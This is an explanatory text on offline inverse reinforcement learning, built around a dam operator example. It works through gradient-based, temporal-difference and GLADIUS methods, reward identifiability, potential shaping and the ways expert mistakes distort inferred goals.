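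Suppose, in a one-day example, that the fitted policy releases 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the archive holds equal numbers of days with releases of 110 and 90. For a bell curve, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the average is the deviation divided by the variance, so it is 0.1 for the larger release and −0.1 for the smaller one. If the flood feature was −3 after the larger releases and −5 after the smaller ones, the formula's estimate is half of (0.1 × −3) plus half of (−0.1 × −5), which is 0.1. A direct comparison gives the same result, since releasing 20 more units improved the flood feature by 2, or 0.1 per unit.

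Finally, the analyst looks for weights that make the slopes cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \nabla_\theta \psi_i(\theta) = 0, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

Without the last condition, weights of zero would always work. No weight may be negative because everyone in the valley agrees that flood safety and water supply are both good.

If raising the average release by one unit increases the flood-safety total by 2 and lowers the supply total by 3, then the slope of the return is 2*w* − 3(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on flood safety and 1 − *w* is the weight on supply. The slope is zero at *w* = 0.6, so a unit of flood safety is worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units of supply to this operator. The three release policies compared earlier gave only a range for this exchange rate. There is a single value here because the operator could have released slightly more or slightly less and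 did neither.

A realistic policy has several parameters, and each one supplies its own equation. Let a second parameter control how strongly releases respond to the lake level, with estimated slopes of 1.1 for flood safety and −1.5 for supply. Alone, these imply a flood weight of 0.577. No weights satisfy both equations exactly, because we have only estimates of the slopes. GIRL therefore makes the combined slope as small as possible:

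$$\min_{w \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1} \left\| \widehat{\nabla_\theta \psi}\, w \right\|_2^2$$

The matrix $\widehat{\nabla_\theta \psi}$ has one row for each policy parameter and one column for each feature. In the example, the program minimises (5*w* − 3)² + (2.6*w* − 1.5)², which gives weights of about 0.595 and 0.405. The value of *w* is closer to 0.6, which fits the first row, than to 0.577, which fits the second, only because the numbers in the first row are larger, and those numbers may not be more accurate.

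### Allowing for noise in the slopes

In 2020 Ramponi and four co-authors corrected this with Σ-GIRL, in which Σ describes the noise in the estimated slopes. They treat the estimated matrix as the true one plus bell-shaped noise with covariance Σ/*n*. Their method then finds the weights and the corrected matrix that together make the estimate most probable, on condition that the corrected slopes cancel exactly. This reduces to

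$$\min_{w \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1} \left\| \widehat{\nabla_\theta \psi}\, w \right\|^2_{\left[(w \otimes I_d)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (w \otimes I_d)\right]^{-1}}$$

where *d* is the number of policy parameters, *I<sub>d</sub>* is the identity matrix and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which applies each feature's weight to the noise in that feature's slopes. If the noise in different rows is unrelated, the formula squares what remains of each row's slope, divides it by its variance, and adds up the results. A precisely estimated row then counts for more than a vague one.

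If each slope in the first row has a standard error of 0.5 and each slope in the second row has a standard error of 0.05, the flood weight becomes 0.578, almost exactly what the second row implies. If the standard errors are reversed, it becomes 0.600. GIRL gives 0.595 in both cases.

The analyst must also estimate Σ from the archive, which can be hard. With six policy parameters and two features, there are 12 slopes, and their covariance matrix has 78 distinct entries. Sixty yearly trajectories are not many for estimating 78 entries, so in practice analysts adjust the estimated matrix to keep it stable.

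Neither version solves a planning problem, so they need little computation. They also handle continuous releases, and researchers have extended Σ-GIRL to several experts and to priorities that change over time.

### When a zero slope misleads

A zero slope is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, because the slope is also zero at a policy that is worse than all its neighbours, and at one that is better than its neighbours but worse than some very different policy. For example, an operator who keeps the lake low might gain nothing by keeping it slightly higher but a great deal by changing strategy completely. GIRL would return weights for this operator just as it would for a perfect one.

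With a single policy parameter and two competing features, some pair of weights always makes the slopes cancel, whatever the operator did. More parameters provide a check, because the same weights have to work for all of them. The example's values, 0.6 and 0.577, are close enough to be reassuring.

If a small change would improve both features, no acceptable weights can make the slopes cancel. With slopes of 2 for flood safety and 1 for supply, GIRL puts all the weight on supply because its slope is smaller. An extreme weight like this may mean that the operator could have done better on both objectives, or that the analyst left out a feature the operator cares about, so it is poor evidence that the operator ignores floods. A feature with the same total under every policy causes a similar problem. Its slope is always zero, so giving it all the weight satisfies the equations perfectly but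 reveals nothing about the operator's goals.

Errors in the fitted policy can do more damage. The slope formula treats differences between releases in the same recorded state as if they were random. Suppose the operator releases more water on mornings when a storm is forecast, and the archive contains no forecasts. Larger releases will then tend to precede floods. If the flood feature in the one-day example were −5 after the larger releases and −3 after the smaller ones, the estimated slope would be −0.1 instead of 0.1, and the analyst would conclude that releasing water causes floods. More years of data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

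Noise is a separate problem that grows with trajectory length. The formula multiplies the feature value on a flooded day in December by a sum over every release since January, though most of those releases had nothing to do with the flood. Floods are also rare. If the lake reached the town square in six of the sixty years, those six years provide nearly all the information about the flood slope. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many years of records, or 240.

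### Using the next recorded day

Economists reached a model-free method differently, by building on Hotz and Miller's two-step method, which originally required both observed choice frequencies and transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt remove the need for transition probabilities with *temporal-difference learning*, a standard reinforcement learning technique that uses each recorded next day in place of an average over all possible next days. Rawat and Rust regard this combination as a promising way to bring the two fields together.

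The method splits the value of an action into parts that do not depend on the unknown weights. Let *h<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be the discounted total of feature *i* that follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and then behaving as the operator usually does. Let *g*(*s*, *a*) be the corresponding total of the unobserved advantages from tomorrow onwards. Leaving out a constant that does not affect choices, they satisfy

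$$h_i(s,a) = \phi_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h_i(s',a') \mid s,a\right]$$

$$g(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a'\mid s') + g(s',a') \mid s,a\right]$$

where *s′* and *a′* are tomorrow's state and action. The action value is then *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>k</sub>h<sub>k</sub>* + *g*. Once the analyst has estimates of *h* and *g*, finding the weights is an ordinary softmax regression.

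To estimate *h<sub>i</sub>*, the analyst can write it as a weighted sum of simple functions *b*(*s*, *a*), such as the lake level, its square, and its product with the release. The coefficients ω<sub>*i*</sub> come from a single calculation over all pairs of consecutive days:

$$\hat\omega_i = \left[\sum b(s,a)\big(b(s,a) - \gamma\, b(s',a')\big)^{\top}\right]^{-1} \sum b(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

In the simplest case, the only function is the constant 1. If the farms are short by an average of 0.3 units a day and γ is 0.99, the formula gives 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30, the discounted total of a shortage that continues at that rate forever. With thirty functions, a computer has to invert a 30 × 30 matrix, however many states the lake has.

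Adusumilli and Eckardt also offer a more flexible version, called approximate value iteration. It begins with a guess at *h<sub>i</sub>*, adds today's feature to the discounted guess for tomorrow, and trains a program to predict the sum from today's state and action. The prediction becomes the new guess, and the process repeats. Almost any machine-learning prediction method will work, including random forests and neural networks.

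They suggest 20 rounds by default, or continuing until the guesses stop changing much. The second option is safer for a dam because, in their error bound, the contribution of the initial guess is multiplied by γ each round. With γ at 0.99 per day, 83% of it remains after 19 updates, and reducing it to 1% would take about 460 updates. A good initial guess, such as the answer from the matrix formula, reduces the number of rounds needed.

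The estimates of *h* and *g* converge more slowly than an ordinary average, which would normally slow the estimates of the weights too. Adusumilli and Eckardt derive a correction that prevents this, so the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, even with continuous states. They tested the methods on simulated firms deciding whether to enter a market, with five continuous state variables and seven unknown parameters. The methods' average squared error was about a tenth that of two-step estimators that divide the states into bins.

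Some of the assumptions fit a dam badly. The theory assumes many similar decision-makers, each observed for a short time, but the archive covers one operator over decades. The theory also requires every action to have a probability safely above zero in every state, but an operator will practically never close the gates when water is about to enter the square. The formula for *g* contains the logarithm of these probabilities, so estimating 0.001 instead of 0.01 changes the logarithm by 2.3, even though sixty years of records would hardly be enough to tell the two apart.

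### GLADIUS

The methods so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a neural network to estimate the action values *Q*(*s*, *a*) and then computes the reward from them.

The network's softmax probabilities must match the expert's choices. In each state, its values must also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for one *anchor action*, whose reward the analyst already knows. The anchor is necessary because choices depend only on differences between action values. Without the Bellman condition, the training would be behavioural cloning, which Kang and colleagues show is a strictly easier problem.

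The Bellman equation is hard to check without transition probabilities because each record shows only one of the possible outcomes. Suppose the anchor action has a reward of 0, γ is 0.9, and tomorrow's value is 10 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry, with equal chances. The correct action value today is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. But each record contains either a wet or a dry tomorrow, so this value appears to be wrong by 4.5 every time, and the average squared error is 20.25 even though the value is exactly right. A program that minimised this error would tend to make tomorrow's values too similar, understating how much the weather matters, and more data would not correct this.

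GLADIUS adds a second network, ζ(*s*, *a*), that predicts tomorrow's value on average. Here it would learn 15, and tomorrow's actual value would differ from this by 5 in either direction. Multiplying the squared difference by γ² gives 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, exactly the amount to subtract. The full problem is

$$\min_Q \max_\zeta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum \left[-\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \mathbf{1}_{a=a_0}\left\{\big(r + \gamma V_Q(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \gamma^2\big(V_Q(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2\right\}\right]$$

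where *N* is the number of recorded transitions, *a*<sub>0</sub> is the anchor action, *r* is its known reward, and *V<sub>Q</sub>* is the soft value computed from *Q*. The algorithm alternates between the networks, improving ζ's predictions and then adjusting *Q*. At the end, the reward for any action is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γζ(*s*, *a*). Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid the same trap by keeping the prediction for tomorrow fixed while they update the one for today.

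Training a neural network usually risks settling on a poor solution. Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the best one, because under their assumptions the gradient is zero only there. The remaining optimisation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The error due to limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of records. In simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including a version with very many states, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods.

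The proof requires that the network can represent the true action values and can adjust the value at every recorded state and action separately. The second condition takes at least one parameter per value. With 22,000 distinct recorded states and ten possible releases, that is at least 220,000 parameters, which is modest for a neural network.

The anchor is harder to choose for a dam. Economists studying shoppers can often set the reward for buying nothing to zero, but a dam has no such neutral action. Even keeping the gates closed deprives the farms of water in August and endangers the town in a wet November, and the analyst is trying to find out how large those harms are.

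| | GIRL and Σ-GIRL | Temporal-difference estimation | GLADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Continuous or a finite list | A finite list | A finite list |
| Form of the reward | Weighted features | Weighted features | Any function the network can represent |
| Assumption about the expert | No small change to the policy would help | Softmax choice | Softmax choice |
| Needed in advance | Features, discount factor | Features, discount factor | Anchor rewards, discount factor |

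Kang and colleagues object that approximate value iteration is a type of method that can diverge even with unlimited data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) also lists divergence, along with bias caused by the choice of basis functions, among the limits of the econometric methods. Adusumilli and Eckardt do prove convergence, but they assume that the prediction program can learn the target in every round, while the examples of divergence assume only that it can represent the final answer. Adusumilli and Eckardt also compute totals for the same policy that produced their records, which removes one well-known cause of divergence. The objection is therefore strongest when the program fits the intermediate targets poorly, and an analyst can look for signs of this by checking whether the guesses converge.

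### What the archive leaves out

Old records contain no evidence about decisions the operator never faced, and no algorithm can supply it. Kang and colleagues therefore aim to recover the reward only in states that the expert's policy reaches. If the lake has never risen more than two metres above its reference level, the records give GLADIUS no evidence about the reward at three metres. A reward made of weighted features still gives a value there, but only because the analyst chose a formula for the flood penalty and assumed that it holds at that level.

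Missing actions are as much of a problem as missing states. All these methods learn by comparing different decisions made in similar circumstances, so they could learn very little from a perfectly consistent operator. If every release followed exactly from the state, GIRL could not estimate its slopes, and the softmax methods would encounter probabilities of zero.

Even once the reward is known, the archive may not be enough to use it. Kang and colleagues note that if the valley introduced a fine for flooding, an analyst could add it to the recovered reward and learn a new policy from the existing records. But if engineers enlarged the dam's outlet, the analyst would need a model of how the altered lake behaves. Adusumilli and Eckardt recommend estimating such a model separately, after the preferences, so that its errors do not affect the weights.

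Records of beginners' decisions may provide some of the missing variety. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out that a driver learning a new circuit gets into situations, some of them dangerous, that an expert avoids. They assume that the learner changes policy in the direction that increases the return, and look for the weights that best explain the changes. In the earlier example, where the slopes were 2 and −3, a new operator who gradually raises the average release must be giving flood safety a weight of more than 0.6, since otherwise the change would lower the return.

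Their error bound for a single observed change shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, but it grows when the recorded states are too alike or when the features respond to the policy in nearly the same way. They also show that errors in the estimated slopes can leave a bias that observing more learning steps does not remove. They tested the method on programs learning in a simulated grid world and on simulated robots. A human trainee might improve less steadily or copy a senior colleague, and the weights would then describe something other than the trainee's own priorities.

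## Why do the same decisions fit many different goals?

More records make an estimate of the operator's reward less noisy, but many reward functions would fit equally well even if an analyst knew exactly how often the operator chooses each release in each state. A reward is *identifiable* when the data and the assumptions leave only one candidate. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that having several candidates is not a problem if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. A program that will run the same lake under the same conditions can usually use any of them. The choice between them matters if a water authority wants to know what its operator cares about or to plan for a drier climate.

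### Constants and scale

Adding the same number to every reward changes no decision. If the operator earned 5 extra points every day, with γ at 0.99, the return of every policy would rise by 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so the best policy would stay the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the archive whether the operator regards a typical day as good or bad. Researchers aim to identify the reward only "up to a constant".

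Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the softmax model it does change behaviour, because larger rewards make the operator's choices more consistent, but a smaller σ has exactly the same effect. Call 1/σ the *sharpness* of the operator's choices, and return to the operator who releases water on 80% of high-lake mornings. As before, releasing serves only flood safety and holding serves only supply. If the two weights add up to 1 and *w* is the flood weight, the record requires

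$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\big[w-(1-w)\big] = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386$$

A sharpness of 2 gives a flood weight of about 0.85, and a sharpness of 4 gives about 0.67. The operator would then value a unit of flood safety at 5.5 units of supply in the first case and 2.1 in the second, and both values fit the record perfectly. An analyst who fixes σ for convenience therefore partly determines the estimated weight.

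Mornings with a different trade-off can show which sharpness is right. Suppose that on some mornings releasing protects the town twice as much for the same loss of supply. The operator would be expected to release on about 96% of those mornings if the sharpness is 2, and on 98% if it is 4. It would take a few hundred such mornings to tell the difference.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The analyst picks any function *h* that gives each state a number, its potential, and changes the reward to

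$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s)$$

Each morning the operator's reward goes up by the discounted potential of tomorrow's state and down by the potential of today's. The amount subtracted tomorrow cancels the amount added today, on average, and the same happens every day after that. Over the whole future only −*h*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains, where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

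A simple example is a lake with only two levels, low and high. Holding water today leads to a high lake tomorrow, and releasing it leads to a low one, regardless of today's level. Releasing gives a reward of 0.5, holding gives 0, and γ is 0.9, so the best policy is to release every day. We then assign the high lake a potential of 1 and the low lake a potential of 0.

| Lake today | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
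|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | Hold | 0 | 0.9 |
| High | Release | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| High | Hold | 0 | −0.1 |

Under the shaped reward, holding water when the lake is low gives 0.4 more reward today than releasing it. But holding leads to a high lake, where both actions give 1 less than they do at a low lake, a loss worth 0.9 today. Releasing is therefore better by 0.5, the same margin as under the true reward. Someone who read the shaped reward as a list of priorities would still conclude that the operator prefers storing water to supplying the farms.

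The two rewards can favor different actions when the environment changes. Suppose a drought keeps the lake low whether the operator releases or holds water. Today's action no longer affects tomorrow's lake level, so only today's reward matters. The true reward favors releasing, by 0.5 to 0, while the shaped reward favors holding, by 0.9 to 0.5. The shaped reward gives 0.9 for holding because holding used to lead to a high lake. It still gives 0.9 during the drought, so a controller trained on it would deprive the farms of water without raising the lake.

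Small changes can be harmless. If holding led to a high lake 90% of the time, releasing would still be better under the shaped reward, by 0.41 instead of 0.5. Holding becomes better only when that chance falls below 44%.

An analyst could try to avoid the problem by letting the reward depend on tomorrow's state as well as today's. The bonus for a high lake would then apply only if the lake became high, and this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under any transition probabilities. However, Skalse and colleagues show that such a reward is ambiguous in another way, because decisions depend only on its average over tomorrow's possible states. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, a release that always earns a reward of 0.5 is indistinguishable from one that earns 1.5 when it rains and −0.5 when it stays dry. In a drought, these two rewards also lead to opposite decisions.

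### How many rewards fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of possible rewards for a softmax expert who plans with the soft Bellman equation. The analyst can choose any function *v* that gives each state a value. Exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$R(s,a) = \sigma\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

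Any *v* is compatible with the policy. For a lake with 730,000 states and ten possible releases, the reward has 7.3 million numbers, ten per state. The policy supplies only nine independent numbers per state, because its ten probabilities must add up to 1, so one number per state remains free. All the rewards in the set are shaped versions of one another.

With σ at 1 and *v* at zero everywhere, the formula gives the reward log π(*a* | *s*), which Rawat and Rust note always fits perfectly. For the operator who releases on 80% of high-lake mornings, the reward is −0.223 for releasing and −1.609 for holding. It fits at every discount factor because all states have a value of zero, so the future doesn't affect the calculation. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces the finding that decisions alone cannot reveal the discount factor to work by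 Rust in 1994 and by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

Using log π as the reward mixes the goal with the environment. Take an operator who holds water on 80% of low-lake mornings because the farms will need it in August. Today's reward might favour releasing by 0.5, while the future value of the stored water favours holding by 1.886. The log π reward contains only the net difference, 1.386 in favour of holding, with all of it counted as today's reward. It would therefore still favour holding even if a drought made holding useless.

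Even more rewards fit the expert's decisions if the expert always takes the best action. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward can then give any positive number to the expert's chosen action in each state and zero to every other action.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few known features excludes most shaped rewards, because a few features can rarely reproduce the change that a potential makes. A shaped reward is unlikely to fit this form if the features are a flood penalty and a shortfall penalty, but it could if they are the volume stored and the volume released. If the expected inflow is the same every day, we can use the stored volume as the potential. With γ at 0.99, this changes the reward by −0.01 per unit stored and −0.99 per unit released, plus a constant. An analyst could shift the two weights in this proportion without changing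 any decision.

An anchor action, such as the one GLADIUS needs, also removes the ambiguity. If the analyst knows the reward of some action *a*<sub>0</sub> in every state, Cao and colleagues' formula becomes one equation per state:

$$v(s) = R(s,a_0) - \sigma\log\pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a_0)\,v(s')$$

These equations have a single solution, which determines the reward of every other action. The calculation is easiest when the anchor action ends the process. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction and can stop after any episode. If stopping has a reward of zero, nothing follows it, and σ is 1, the value of still having the choice is −log of the probability of stopping. This value is 1.6 at an episode where 20% of readers stop and 3.0 at one where 5% do.

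Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even though the model still fits perfectly. On the two-level lake, suppose holding water at a high lake has a true reward of −1 because it endangers the town, and all other rewards are as before. An analyst who sets the reward for holding to 0 at both levels will estimate the reward for releasing as 1.4 at a low lake and 2.4 at a high one, although the true reward is 0.5 at both. Suppose the valley then charges the operator 1 for each release during a drought. At a low lake, the operator would hold, because the reward for releasing is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The analyst would predict a release, because 1.4 − 1 is positive.

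An error in the assumed reward of a baseline choice is a problem when it varies from state to state, because an error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to the recovered rewards. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) cautions that setting the baseline reward to zero is harmless when people make a single choice but not when their choices affect what they face later.

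### Observing decisions in more than one environment

Potential shaping depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a shaped reward that fits one environment may fail in another. The table shows how often a softmax operator with σ = 1 would release water at a low lake under each of the two rewards compared earlier.

| Conditions | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
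| Usual lake, γ = 0.9 | 62% | 62% |
| Drought keeps the lake low | 62% | 40% |
| Usual lake, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 52% |

We can tell the two rewards apart using records from the drought, or records of a second operator who has the same reward but cares less about the future, but not using records from the usual lake alone.

Cao and colleagues prove that two softmax experts are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the experts share it and that their environments or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when some potential in one environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as some potential in the other, because the change then cannot be detected from observations in either environment.

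Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

Here |*S*| is the number of states, *m* is the number of actions, *I* is the identity matrix, and *T* contains the transition probabilities for one action in one environment. The matrix has a column for each state in each environment because each expert's state values are unknown. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns, and the missing 1 corresponds to the constant that nobody can identify. If holding keeps an already high lake high in the drought, the matrix for the two-level lake under usual conditions and drought has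 four columns and a rank of 3, so the two sets of records together identify the reward up to a constant.

If experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition for identifying the reward is that actions affect the next day's state in sufficiently varied ways. Rawat and Rust cite 2024 work by Yao and colleagues showing that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards. A single expert with a deadline may also be enough to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same until a known end date, and the analyst knows the value of the final state, the change in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. Their conditions are that the expert can reach every state by a common date and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits to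 states. The analyst also needs many records of the same period, because the expert's policy changes from day to day.

### Rain, wind and other things nobody controls

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward if part of the state, such as rain, evolves unaffected by the actions or the rest of the state. An operator who enjoys wet days would make the same releases as one who hates them, because neither can change the weather.

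This particular ambiguity does not affect predictions of releases as long as the operator cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues found that rewards can be useful in new environments even when the data do not identify them. The observed experts are enough if watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

They tested this on a simulated grid in which a random wind pushes the agent one step. After observing four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an agent that behaved optimally under a new pattern, although they still had not identified the reward. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the uncontrollable part was a productivity shock. Records from two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the recovered reward still produced the right behaviour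 when the shocks were much larger. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could identify it exactly.

These results require the experts to share one reward, but two dam operators may have different goals. Rolland and colleagues suggest that observing a single expert in a changing environment could work instead, if the expert keeps the same goal and adapts to each change. One example might be a dam operator's decisions in the years before and after engineers enlarged the lake's outlet.

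### Environments that are almost the same

The rank condition assumes that the analyst knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can badly mislead an analyst who has a finite number of records. Its example has two states, two actions and an expert who wants to be in one of the states. In one environment, the actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert chooses at random. In the other, one action in one state has a tiny effect on it.

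The rank condition holds however tiny the effect is, so an analyst who knew the policies exactly could identify the reward. But the opposite reward, which favours the state the expert wants to avoid, fits the expert's decisions perfectly in one environment and almost perfectly in the other. An analyst with a realistic number of records could easily choose it. In a new environment where the actions have a large effect, an agent with the opposite reward would steer towards that state.

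Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that are undetectable from its records, and these sets are flat spaces, like planes through a common point. The *principal angles* between the spaces show how close a change that is undetectable in one environment comes to being undetectable in the other. When the angles are small, a slight error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward. If the angles are large enough, they guarantee that a reward under which both experts are close to optimal will work well in any environment with the same states and actions. With a single expert, they can guarantee this only for environments close to the original, which include the lake where holding works 90% of the time but not the drought.

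### Choosing where to watch the expert

Most analysts cannot change the environments they study, but a robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface much more cheaply than it can hire someone to demonstrate the task again. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing among a fixed list of environments. The program first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it selects the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are most uncertain. It repeats this selection after each new batch of demonstrations.

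The method assumes a softmax expert with a known σ and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Under these assumptions, the largest loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, some loss may remain however many demonstrations there are, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that cannot be inferred from any of the listed environments.

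In a test with 100 simulated mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. The version that begins with a round of cycling, which the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The program often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. Active choice brought no benefit when all the environments revealed the same information.

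The experts in these tests were programs that followed the assumed model exactly. A human expert might make mistakes that the model does not allow for, which would add more ambiguity. For a dam, the nearest equivalent to these tests would be to ask the operator to manage a simulated lake through droughts and storms chosen for the test.

### Using the whole set

An analyst with one environment and no further assumptions still has to choose a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of doing so. Many methods pick one reward from the set that fits the expert's decisions, though it may not be close to the true one. A more cautious method minimises the worst-case loss over the set, which can be hard to compute and may sacrifice a lot to guard against unlikely goals. Lazzati and Metelli prefer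 to minimise the average loss over the set. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning with the average reward, or *centroid*.

The set of rewards that fit the expert's decisions is unbounded, so its average depends on where the analyst cuts it off. Analysts commonly limit each reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the data. They instead limit the state values and the gaps between action values, which makes all the relevant policies equally likely at the start.

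For a softmax expert who plans with the soft Bellman equation, their centroid is log π(*a* | *s*), apart from scale. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the free values *v* are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero, leaving only the log π term. The analyst can estimate this reward by counting decisions, without knowing the transition probabilities. The reward also leads to a policy that is optimal for the true reward in the original environment.

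It has no such guarantee in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids on a grid with reversed controls, where pressing left moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though those actions now had different effects. Planning with log π would likewise lead the water-saving operator's replacement to hold water in a drought. Averaging avoids choosing arbitrarily among the candidates, but it adds no information beyond what is in the records.

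### Predictions that hold anyway

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the set. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues in 2021 and by van der Laan and colleagues in 2026 on which predictions have this property. The fine for flooding mentioned earlier is a simple case, because it does not change how the lake behaves. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, adding the fine to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still predict the same releases. An analyst can therefore predict the effect of the fine without knowing which reward is correct.

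The analyst still needs to know how large the fine is in the units of the reward, so the scale matters. A change that multiplies part of the reward is riskier. If the farms' demand doubled the benefit of every release, doubling the estimated reward for releasing would also double any potential contained in it. Changes to the transition probabilities, such as a drought or a larger outlet, carry the same risk.

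Even adding a known amount to a recovered reward is safe only if the discount factor is right. A change in engine price only adds a known amount to the cost of each replacement, but Rust's forward-looking and myopic models of Harold Zurcher gave different predictions about replacements at new prices because they used different discount factors.

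## What if the expert makes mistakes?

Even a perfect expert's decisions can be explained by more than one reward. Real operators also misread gauges, stick to habits and trust bad forecasts, so their releases depend on their skill as well as their goals. An analyst who misjudges that skill will usually infer the wrong goals.

### Four ways that behaviour can mislead

| Cause | Example at the dam | Does the softmax choice model cover it? |
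|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The operator misreads a gauge | Yes, if costlier slips are rarer |
| Systematic bias | The operator holds water out of habit | No |
| False beliefs | The operator overestimates the chance of a storm | Only if the analyst models those beliefs |
| Limited attention | The operator skips the forecast on quiet days | In a simple case |

The softmax model assumes that experts make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but not all mistakes follow this pattern. Suppose that on one morning in ten the operator chooses at random between releasing and holding, whatever the stakes. If releasing is better, the operator releases on 95% of mornings. With σ at 1, the analyst concludes that releasing is worth log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 more than holding. The analyst gets the same estimate whether a flood threatens the town or almost nothing is at stake.

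A bias is worse because it does not average out. Suppose releasing is truly better by 0.5, but habit makes the operator act as if holding were worth 1 more than it is. With σ at 1, the operator releases on only 38% of mornings. The analyst infers that holding is better by 0.5, treats the releases as slips, and builds a controller that always holds. The operator was losing 0.31 per morning on average, and the controller loses 0.5 because it also holds on the mornings when the operator would have correctly released.

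False beliefs are hard to separate from priorities because decisions depend on the product of the two. If an operator acts as though closed gates carry an expected flood harm of 2 units of supply, they could believe that the chance of a flood is 10% and count its harm as 20 units, or believe that the chance is 20% and count the harm as 10. If the true chance is 10% and the analyst assumes that the operator knows this, an operator who believed 20% will seem to care twice as much about floods as they do.

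Softmax choices can come from limited attention rather than clumsiness. Rawat and Rust describe Matejka and McKay's 2015 model of *rational inattention*, in which a person first decides how much effort to put into learning about the options, with effort measured by entropy, and then chooses. If the options look equally good beforehand, the choices follow the softmax formula, and σ reflects how much effort it takes to get information. An operator who sometimes picks the worse release may therefore be saving effort sensibly. But the model covers only a single decision. A dam operator learns about the lake from day to day, so a version for repeated decisions would have to include the operator's current beliefs in the state.

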